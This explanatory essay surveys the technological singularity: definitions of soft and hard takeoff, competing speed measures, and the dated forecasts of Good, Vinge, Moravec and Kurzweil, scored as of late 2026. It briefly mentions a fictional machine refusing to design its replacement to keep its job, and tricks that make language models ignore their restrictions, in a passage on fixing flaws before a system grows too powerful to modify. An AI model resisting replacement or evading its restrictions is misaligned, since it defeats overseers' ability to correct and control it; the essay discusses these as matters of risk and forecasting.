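# The technological singularity: what futurists agree and disagree on about gradual and sudden takeoff

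## What do "singularity", "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which intelligence greater than any human's makes technological change too fast, or too strange, for earlier ways of predicting the future to work. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, though some have suggested brain implants or copies of human brains running on computers. Futurists have argued for decades about how suddenly it would come. In a soft takeoff, machines would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it over years or decades, giving society time to respond. In a hard takeoff, the same change would take minutes, days or months.

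The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity stops being well defined, often because it becomes infinite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) defines a singularity as infinite change in something observable within a finite time. He illustrates this with an argument he credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that they are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so infinitely many doublings fit within that time. Hutter thinks the laws of physics would probably stop the process short of infinity.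 Most other writers use the word more loosely, for enormous but finite change. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, people have used the word so inconsistently that researchers in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) have mostly dropped it.

### Human-level AI and what comes after it

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Writers differ on how much work it must do and which people it must match. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, lists eight definitions. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must do most economically valuable work at or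 above human level. Some forecasters use a much stricter definition, under which a system must equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Dan Hendrycks and his co-workers instead scored AI systems on ten domains of human cognition, and in 2025 they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 57 per cent.

Forecasts for AGI differ by decades depending on the definition. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. A date for AGI therefore means little unless we know how its author defines the term.

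Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, described several milestones beyond the human level. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, an AI first reaches "crossover", where it does most of the work of improving itself. It then becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and after that it reaches "strong superintelligence".

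Recursive self-improvement would drive a takeoff. An AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved system can then make further improvements. This process need not have a definite starting date. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the forecasts of the researcher Tom Davidson, starts its example with a coding assistant that does 1 per cent of the work of building the next AI. Later systems might do 2, 5 or 50 per cent, and an AI that could do anything a human does could do all of it.

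At first the loop is feeble. *Superintelligence 6* has a worked case. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and suppose Google's own staff spend half a per cent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would. That is recursive self-improvement in the literal sense, and nobody would notice it. Past crossover, most of the effort comes from the system that the effort is improving, and the feedback begins to matter. Bostrom writes the general relation as a fraction:

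rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. A self-improving AI increases optimization power. If further gains also become harder to find, recalcitrance rises too, and the equation alone does not determine which rises faster.

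The loop can also include hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between AI that writes better AI software, AI that designs better chips, and AI that produces more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training a new model, while producing more chips requires building factories. So someone who thinks better software is enough will tend to expect a faster takeoff than someone who thinks factories are also needed.

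If the feedback loop is strong enough to take AI to superintelligence, the result is called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has spent much of his career on the idea, traces the term to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good.

### Three schools of singularity talk

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several claims, sometimes in the same conversation. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

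Yudkowsky named the first school Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, which is too little because new technology speeds up the development of more technology. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a careful forecaster can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. His chief example of an advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

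The Event Horizon school is associated with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, and Yudkowsky regards its meaning of "singularity" as the original one. It holds that once technology produces minds better than human ones, the future will differ in kind from the past, not just in its technology. In the strong form of this view, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do would require being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level. The example doesn't fully support the strong claim, because even a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can predict with some confidence who will win.

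Yudkowsky listed Good and himself under Intelligence Explosion. Technology has always come from minds, so a technology that makes better minds creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to nine more in total and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, each round is 10 per cent bigger than the last, and growth continues until something outside the loop stops it. Yudkowsky expected the process to produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before it reached physical limits.

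A person can hold all three core claims, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, to make predictions about 2099, and smarter-than-human AI appears before then. An Event Horizon believer will object that nobody can forecast past the date the AI appears. An Intelligence Explosion believer will object that Moore's law will no longer hold after that date, because research will proceed at the speed of electronics rather than human neurons. These two also disagree with each other, because "superintelligence follows rapidly" is itself a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

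Yudkowsky complained that people blend the different schools of thought about the singularity. This matters in practice because accepting that change is accelerating does not, by itself, give a reader reason to expect an intelligence explosion, let alone to predict when one would happen.

### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

"Explosion" also has two meanings. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence itself rises far beyond the human level. Solomonoff's argument about ever-shorter doublings yields only a speed explosion, because the researchers in it become faster but not more intelligent.

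Hutter imagines a simulated world with simulated people in it. If someone speeds up the whole simulation, the people notice nothing, except that the outside world, if they can see it, appears to slow down. If only the people speed up, they can think longer about each observation, but observations arrive more slowly by their own clock, so they reason better with less information. If only their surroundings speed up, they get more information but have less time to reason about it. Decisions may improve in either of the last two cases, but Hutter suspects there is a limit to how far.

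Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that, as *Superintelligence 5* summarizes it, could do what a human does, only faster. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but waiting for a month-long laboratory experiment would feel like about eighty years.

How much extra speed improves skill depends on the task. The perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe is easy to learn, and a player who knows it gains nothing from a faster brain. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation, so a faster machine can keep improving for a very long time. Some differences in intelligence do not seem to come from speed at all. Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, though nobody can say exactly what the difference consists of. He sees no good argument that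 humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, though he cannot rule it out, and he concedes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate.

### How fast is fast?

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Takeoffs can be classified by how long they last, but writers set the boundaries differently. In the glossary of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, a soft takeoff lasts years or decades and a hard takeoff lasts minutes, days or months. Contributors also call a hard takeoff "FOOM". Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used similar boundaries, with a fast takeoff lasting days, weeks or months and a slow one lasting years or decades. Bostrom used three categories, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes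 to days. A six-month takeoff would therefore be hard by LessWrong's definition, fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, and only moderate by Bostrom's.

People care about the speed of takeoff because it determines how much developers can fix along the way. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates this in its textbook with tricks that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. When users discover one today, developers can patch the next version. They could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to find every such flaw before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely.

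The length of a takeoff also depends on where one starts and stops counting, as Davidson's forecasts in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* show. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he first estimated the time between AI being able to readily automate 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and being able to automate all of them. He gave a 50 per cent chance that this takes under three years and a 25 per cent chance that it takes under one. When he counted only tasks in AI research, those chances fell to about 30 and 10 per cent. His view of the technology was the same in both cases, but he expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy. By the time AI could automate 20 per cent of tasks in the economy, the automation of AI research would already be well along and progress would already be quick.

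*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes measuring takeoff by world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 per cent. The economist Robin Hanson puts the present doubling time at about fifteen years, or a little under 5 per cent a year. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore describes an economy growing about four times as fast as today's, with further acceleration to come. The test distinguishes takeoffs by whether the world has already changed dramatically before the most explosive growth begins.

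An economic test can be applied to history. Daniel Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, took estimates of world output since prehistory and looked for any period in which output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. He found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The other exception most likely occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify, so by this standard it was slow. Estimates for the Stone Age economy are sparse and partly guesswork, and two ancient exceptions are too few to give reliable odds, but they suggest that a "fast" transition in Christiano's sense would be rare but not unprecedented.

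The test's weakness is that it measures economic growth rather than progress in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily for years but starts from such a small share of the economy that total output hardly changes until AI is about to dominate it. Output may then never double over four years before it doubles in one, in which case the test counts the takeoff as fast even though the technology developed slowly.

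Takeoffs also differ in continuity. Progress is continuous if each system is somewhat better than the one before, and discontinuous if capability jumps far above the earlier trend. Continuous progress can still be fast. An ability that doubled every month would be about four thousand times greater after a year without ever departing from its trend. CeSIA's textbook treats speed and continuity as separate questions.

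In practice, people use these terms for both the speed of takeoff and its continuity. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated continuity in September 2021, in an exchange published in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. The "soft" position was that investment and capability would ramp up without huge jumps, and the "hard" position was that AGI would come as a phase change. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that policymakers who hear "slow" will predictably picture plenty of time, when the people using the word may only mean "smooth". The essay recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or the older "soft" and "hard".

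An example shows how the measures come apart. Suppose world output doubles over four years. Human-level AI arrives at the end of the fourth year and superintelligence three years after that, and output does not double within a single year until superintelligence exists. For Bostrom this is a moderate takeoff, for Christiano a slow one, and in the LessWrong glossary a soft one. Changing one fact at a time changes some of the labels and leaves others alone:

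| From human-level AI to superintelligence | Bostrom | Christiano | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, after a four-year doubling of output | Moderate | Slow | Soft |
| Three years, with no four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | Moderate | Fast | Soft |
| Six months, after a four-year doubling | Moderate | Slow | Hard |
| Two days, after a four-year doubling | Fast | Slow | Hard |

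In the last row, Christiano's label is correctly the opposite of the other two, because the economy grows dramatically for years before the final rise, which takes only a weekend. None of the rows shows whether progress was continuous, since three years of progress could come in one large jump or many small steps.

### Arrival, rise and effect on the world

None of these measures specifies when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters call that question "timelines" and call the speed of the rise beyond human level "takeoff speed". An argument about one often doesn't support a conclusion about the other. For example, someone can expect human-level AI in 2030 followed by a thirty-year takeoff, or in 2090 followed by a takeoff that lasts a day.

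An AI capability can exist long before it affects the wider world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. But software spreads more easily. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help to speed its own adoption.

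Some definitions of advanced AI include its effect on society. "Transformative AI", for example, is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so a forecast of when it will arrive is partly a forecast about adoption. Computer scientists tend to forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists tend to forecast its effects. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

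## What did Good, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil expect, and how have their dates fared?

I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil all put dates on the arrival of machine intelligence. Their forecasts predict both when computers will have as much raw power as a human brain and when somebody will know how to make such a computer intelligent, and either prediction can fail without the other. Good's date passed a quarter of a century ago, while the other three forecasts are still partly open.

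### Good: an explosion before 2000

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

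Good's argument gives a reason to think that improvement could continue without human designers. It doesn't show that improvement would be fast, because each new design might be only slightly better than the last and take longer to find. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction analogy, Good assumed without argument that each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement.

Good's explosion also starts later than what people now call a takeoff. It begins with an ultraintelligent machine, which is already far beyond the human level, and a takeoff has roughly ended by then. His one remark about the earlier stage was a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people already had an easier way of making human brains. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be a waste of money, but he thought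 it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

Twice the cost suggests a short gap, because computing capacity was doubling about every two years at the time. A laboratory that could just afford a human-level machine could have bought a computer twice as powerful for the same money two years later. Good didn't make this calculation, and it works only if the extra money would go on hardware. He gave no duration for the explosion either. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, so he allowed for a gradual version of the explosion.

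Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, an opinion he didn't support with a trend line. He estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or about £100 million, which was a thousandth of one economist's estimate of John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world. At the exchange rate of the time, that was less than a three-hundredth of the cost. Good hoped that people and computers working closely together would achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants, and he was sure that large computers would by then run at a billion pulses a second.

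### Vinge: a month or two, or a day or two

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes besides AI, including computer networks and improvements to the human brain.

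Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement in computer hardware, and he acknowledged how little anyone knew about the brain's computing power. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority believed the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing a gap of a factor of a thousand takes fifteen years, and closing one of ten billion takes fifty. Experts who agreed on the trend could therefore have predicted hardware parity in 2007 or in 2042.

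Vinge argues for a fast transition by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mainly by natural selection, which tests each change by whether creatures live or die. Humans can imagine the consequences of an action and discard bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that run such simulations much faster than brains do would bring a similar speed-up. Greater intelligence would then speed up all progress, including progress towards still greater intelligence.

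Vinge expected the singularity to arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he thought it might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models were catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", we would be in the "Post-Human era", which is a hard takeoff by LessWrong's definition. He gave no separate date for human-level AI because he had little doubt that anyone who could build a machine as intelligent as a human could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards.

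Vinge also expected the software for self-aware machines to arrive after the hardware. He thought writing it would take many false starts, so such machines would probably not appear until computers were substantially more powerful than brains. This strengthens the case for a sudden change, though he doesn't draw the connection himself. With computing power to spare, the first successful program can run faster than a person, or in many copies, from its first day. Later writers call this surplus computing power a hardware overhang.

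The weakest point in Vinge's argument is the step from speed to intelligence. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years. But he expects a fast transition because machines will run simulations faster, and faster simulation produces only the weak kind. His argument therefore requires weakly superhuman minds to discover the strong kind quickly, and his analogy with evolution doesn't show how hard that discovery is.

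Unlike most forecasters, Vinge described what would happen if he was wrong. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than people thought, or if machine minds were impossible, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". If the singularity was coming, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. When he started writing science fiction in the 1960s, he thought new ideas took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age.

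### Moravec: a slow flood

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to measure how much computing a brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written computer vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

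1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. He separately estimated its memory at 100 million megabytes, assuming one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons).

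The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that the programs are very efficient. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. His computer would have to reproduce what groups of thousands of neurons accomplish without copying how they do it.

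Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue played with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and was about as good as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which would fit the estimate. This support is weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and a different guess would have favoured a different estimate.

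Moravec then asked when such a computer would be cheap. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to be powerful enough within a decade. But he saw no reason for anyone to spend $20 million on one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Bowden had raised the same objection, and Good had answered that a little more money would buy greater-than-human intelligence. Moravec accepted the objection and based his forecast on when a machine brain would cost about $1,000.

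The date when computers match the human brain depends heavily on how fast they improve. According to Moravec, computing capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s. A typical AI program had about 500 MIPS in 1998 and needed 200,000 times as much to match the brain, or between seventeen and eighteen doublings. Computers would reach that level in 2016 if capacity doubled every year, in 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec himself forecast that home computers would have the power before 2030.

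He used the same measurements to explain why AI had disappointed people. Between 1960 and 1990, the computing power available for a given price rose enormously, but AI researchers kept moving to cheaper machines, so each program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which on his scale is barely the power of an insect. He concluded that thirty years of slow progress were a poor guide to how fast AI would improve once programs had more computing power.

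#### Two different Moravec dates

Moravec expected human-level intelligence to arrive later than the hardware for it. In 1988 he estimated that it would require 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of his later figure. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The 2010 date was for hardware, though some later writers have treated it as his date for human-level AI.

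Moravec's date for human-level machine intelligence moved about ten years later in a decade, even though he thought computers were improving faster than before. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028, according to the book's published description. Kirkus Reviews quotes his opening claim that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038. In 1998, he wrote that machines would cover the last human skills "within another half century", or by about 2048. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he said that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

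Moravec's picture of the change is the most gradual of the four. He imagines human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by computing power, with arithmetic and memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, he had illustrated the difficulty of movement with chess. Carnegie Mellon had built computers that played at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable. He explained the gap by the hundreds of millions of years over which perception and movement had evolved, compared with the very little evolution that had gone into playing chess.

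This makes it hard to say when a takeoff would begin. Computers passed people at arithmetic long ago and by an enormous margin. By the time they match people at the last skill, they will be far ahead at most of the others, so there may never be a machine that is only human-level at everything. In Moravec's account, machines pass the human level through steady improvement, without an intelligence explosion.

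### Kurzweil: sixteen years between two dates

Kurzweil also extrapolates from a trend, but he offers a general reason for it. Under his "law of accelerating returns", each generation of a technology provides the tools to make the next, so development speeds up. Individual technologies reach limits, as vacuum tubes did, but the pressure to keep improving then leads people to find a replacement, and the overall trend continues. Kurzweil claims that this makes the price of computing fall exponentially and predictably, which many critics dispute. He expected programmers to have learned how intelligence works from brain scans by the time the hardware was ready.

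In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince judges in conversation that it is human. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that this would happen. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews every candidate for two hours, which makes the test for this forecast far stricter than for any other early one. Passing it would still be a narrower achievement than matching people across most intellectual work, although Kurzweil treats the two as equivalent.

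His date for the singularity is 2045, and it comes from a separate calculation in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimates that 10¹⁶ calculations per second are enough to match one human brain, so ten billion brains come to 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it will add:

10²⁶ × (10¹² ÷ 10³) = 10³⁵ calculations per second

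That is a billion times the total for all human brains. Kurzweil expected the computing added each year to reach the level of all human brains as early as the 2030s, but he declined to call that the singularity because it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. His 2045 date is when a smooth curve passes a level he considers high enough, and nothing in the calculation makes the change that year more abrupt than the year before.

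The sixteen years Kurzweil puts between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045 imply a soft takeoff. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020 and ten billion times as many by 2045, which means growing about 2.5-fold a year on average. At that rate, the same money would buy 2.5 times as much computing one year after human-level AI arrives, 16 times as much after three years, and about 2.5 million times as much by 2045. In Bostrom's scheme, sixteen years is longer than a typical moderate takeoff and rather short for a slow one.

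But sixteen years probably overstates the time Kurzweil expected between human-level AI and superintelligence. He argues that a machine with human-level language and reasoning will quickly overtake people, because it will also be faster, remember more and share what it learns by copying. On that view, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could exist in the early 2030s. Machine intelligence would then need the rest of the sixteen years to dwarf that of the whole human race. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to the machines during those years, so much of the growth would happen in human minds.

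Kurzweil and Good disagree about self-improvement. Good thought the feedback would begin when a machine could design better machines, and would change the rate of progress. Kurzweil argues that people have always used existing tools to build better ones, so the exponential curve already includes the effect. In his view, self-improving AI keeps the curve going and need not bend it sharply upwards.

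Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Many AI researchers thought 2029 was far too early when he first proposed it, but by 2024 the heads of several AI companies were giving similar or earlier dates.

### The 1998 argument over Vinge's singularity

Vinge's version received the closest scrutiny at the time. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity tended to wander too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did. Good and Moravec were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and an open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members shared an interest in using technology to overcome human limits.

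#### How fast would it be?

Max More, a philosopher, thought that human-level AI was coming but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He accepted Vinge's weak form of superintelligence, a human-level mind that runs faster, since anyone with a human-level program could speed it up. But he pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not worked out how to produce higher intelligence. He saw no reason why AIs would do better without fundamentally better ideas, and thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

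More's second objection was that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations to affect the world. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This objection could be right even if AI itself improved very suddenly.

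Hanson disputed the assumption that smarter designers must make faster progress, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most useful concepts early, and further schooling adds less. Computer tools had made engineers much more capable over decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because chips became harder to design as the engineers improved. If an engineer could keep making herself 1 per cent smarter, and each gain were no harder to find than the last, her intelligence would go to infinity within a finite time, as computer speed does in Solomonoff's argument. Hanson argued instead that a faster mind makes some kinds of work cheaper, which gives the economy a one-off boost but need not raise its growth rate afterwards.

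In an open debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney quoted Vinge's brief defence, which was that machines able to run simulations faster than brains would plausibly make progress look almost vertical compared with the human phase. Hanson replied that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran at the same speed throughout, and that processor speeds had risen enormously in the past century without much change in the rate of progress.

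Finney replied that computers might still make up too small a share of the world's total thinking to matter. If their combined power grew to thousands or millions of times that of all human brains, problem-solving might increase by a similar factor. Hanson agreed that this was a plausible way to think about growth. But he calculated that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, output would double about every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough to match what Vinge expected. Finney's answer explains why the historical record shows no effect, but it also means that the record can't be used as evidence for his view.

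Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave dates closer to Vinge's. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He thought that with adequate hardware, the software might follow in as little as a few years, though he stressed that nobody could be sure. Yudkowsky, then not yet twenty, went further. He claimed that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He shared Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, though his T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", which he called a target, not a prediction.

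#### Would the result be unknowable?

More of the commentators objected to Vinge's claim that the singularity is unknowable than to his claims about its speed. Vinge had said that humans would understand the minds beyond the singularity about as well as goldfish understand us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. He argued that humans have general language and several sciences of the mind, so they might understand the broad nature of a much more capable mind even if they couldn't follow its every thought. He complained that Vinge's readers used the word "unknowable" to shut down discussion and asked Vinge to disown it.

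Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had combined: that change would become extremely rapid, that superintelligence would exist, and that nobody could predict what came next. He accepted that the first two might be true but doubted the third. He pointed out that if nothing after the singularity were predictable, nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well. He thought some predictions were reasonable, such as that a superintelligence would spread into space and that its values would depend on what its makers gave it.

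The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that prediction is a matter of degree. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but observers could give it a high probability. Nielsen added that physics and mathematics would limit even a superintelligence, since some problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently. Finney pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing of human society but still avoids large animals, so it correctly predicts what matters to it about people.

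#### What Vinge conceded

Vinge said he had never meant that anything becomes infinite, and he agreed that the name "singularity" wrongly suggests it. He conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's claim that a mind at the human level can understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured strong unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He still found a milder claim very credible, namely that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from earlier progress and be harder to understand.

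He did not abandon the idea of a fast transition, though he wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He worried most about a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two states each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, and each taking bigger risks as the race neared its end.

Vinge also took the possibility of no singularity more seriously than most of his critics did. Half in jest, he proposed a law that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Multiplying the hardware's power by a thousand would then always add the same amount, and projects would keep failing because they were too complex. He suggested watching how people built the largest systems. He would bet on failure if they kept writing deterministic software by conventional engineering, but would expect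 the singularity if they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology more than engineering. The neural networks behind today's AI fit the second description much better, since they learn from data and their builders often can't predict what they will do.

Vinge called betting on the outcome foolish, but he still ranked the possibilities. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff arising from large numbers of small distributed processes. Second was no singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Tied for last on his list were the enhancement of human intelligence and a gentle, gradual merging of people and machines into a kind of global organism.

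Hanson gave up at this point. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific theory to defend, but now concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that superhuman minds would bring big changes. Hanson thought Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were separate from the concept, and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on them. This is somewhat harsh, since Vinge's 1993 paper does give a reason for the speed. But Vinge never estimated how much a given increase in thinking speed would accelerate progress, and Hanson needed that estimate to test the claim.

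### How the dates look in late 2026

The hardware forecasts have done better than the intelligence forecasts whose dates have passed.

| Forecast | Concerns | Date given | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: large computers run at a billion pulses a second | Hardware | 1980 | About twenty years late |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | Intelligence | By 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | Intelligence | By 2023 | Doubtful |
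| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | Intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Correct that it would not come before 2005; otherwise open |
| Moravec: 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million | Hardware | Before 2010 | Met |
| Moravec: 100 million MIPS in home computers | Hardware | Before 2030 | Roughly met for speed, far short for memory |
| Moravec: robots with human intelligence are common | Intelligence | About 2038 | Open |
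| Moravec: machines match the last human skills | Intelligence | About 2048 | Open |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 | Hardware | About 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | Intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | Intelligence | 2045 | Open |

Good's main forecast failed. He had claimed only that the machine was more likely than not, so one miss doesn't prove that his odds were unreasonable in 1965. But he had been sure of his hardware forecast, and processors reached a billion pulses a second around 2000, some twenty years later than he expected. He was more accurate about method. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network that learned by reinforcement and handled ordinary language, which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026.

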